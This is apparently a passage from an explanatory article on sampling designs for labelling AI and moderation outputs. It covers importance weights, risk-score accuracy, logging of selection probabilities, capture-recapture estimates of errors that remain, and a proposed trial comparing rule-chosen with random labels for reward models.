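In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. If two posts have the same number of views and risk scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is 9 times as likely to be drawn with γ = 1 and about 6,500 times as likely with γ = 4. At γ = 4, a violation with a low score is almost never drawn, but when it is, its very large weight distorts the estimate.

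Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated risk score less accurate while keeping γ at 1. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, and the confidence interval widened by 27% for a moderate loss of accuracy and 63% for a severe one. With strict ranking, experts would have found fewer violations, and no one could have told from the labels whether violations had become rarer or the score had become worse. But the simulated scores separated good posts from bad ones quite well. Confident errors, where a violation gets a very low risk score, would be harder to measure because those posts would have only a tiny chance of being selected.

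These calculations are possible later only if the system records each output's chance of selection at the time. Pinterest stores this information for every sampled post, along with the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model. When a day's estimate looks unusual, Pinterest sends the violations that influenced it most to specialists, who decide whether each reflects a false detection, an unclear policy or a new kind of threat.

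The log should also record every rule that would have selected an output, even if another rule selected it first. These records show which rules find errors that the others miss, and the overlap between rules can give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one rule finds 40 bad outputs and another finds 30, with 20 in common. If the rules worked independently, the total would be about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, so about ten would remain after the 50 already found. Selection rules often miss the same outputs, so the true number is probably higher.

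Small differences in the log are easy to overrate. If 100 outputs chosen for novelty include three errors and 100 chosen at random include one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the evidence for mixed designs concerns measuring error rates. None of the reward-model trials covered so far compared using a rule to choose every output for labeling with choosing some of them at random. The BAL-PM results support combining scores, but they don't show whether adding a random share helps. Meta's ranking system also sends some posts to reviewers because their labels would be informative, but its trial did not test that feature separately.

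An organisation could run the missing test with a few thousand labels. It would train one reward model on outputs chosen by a rule, one on random outputs and one on an even mixture, each with the same number of labels. The test set should be a separate random sample, because a test set chosen by the rule would overrepresent the kind of output the first model saw most often in training.
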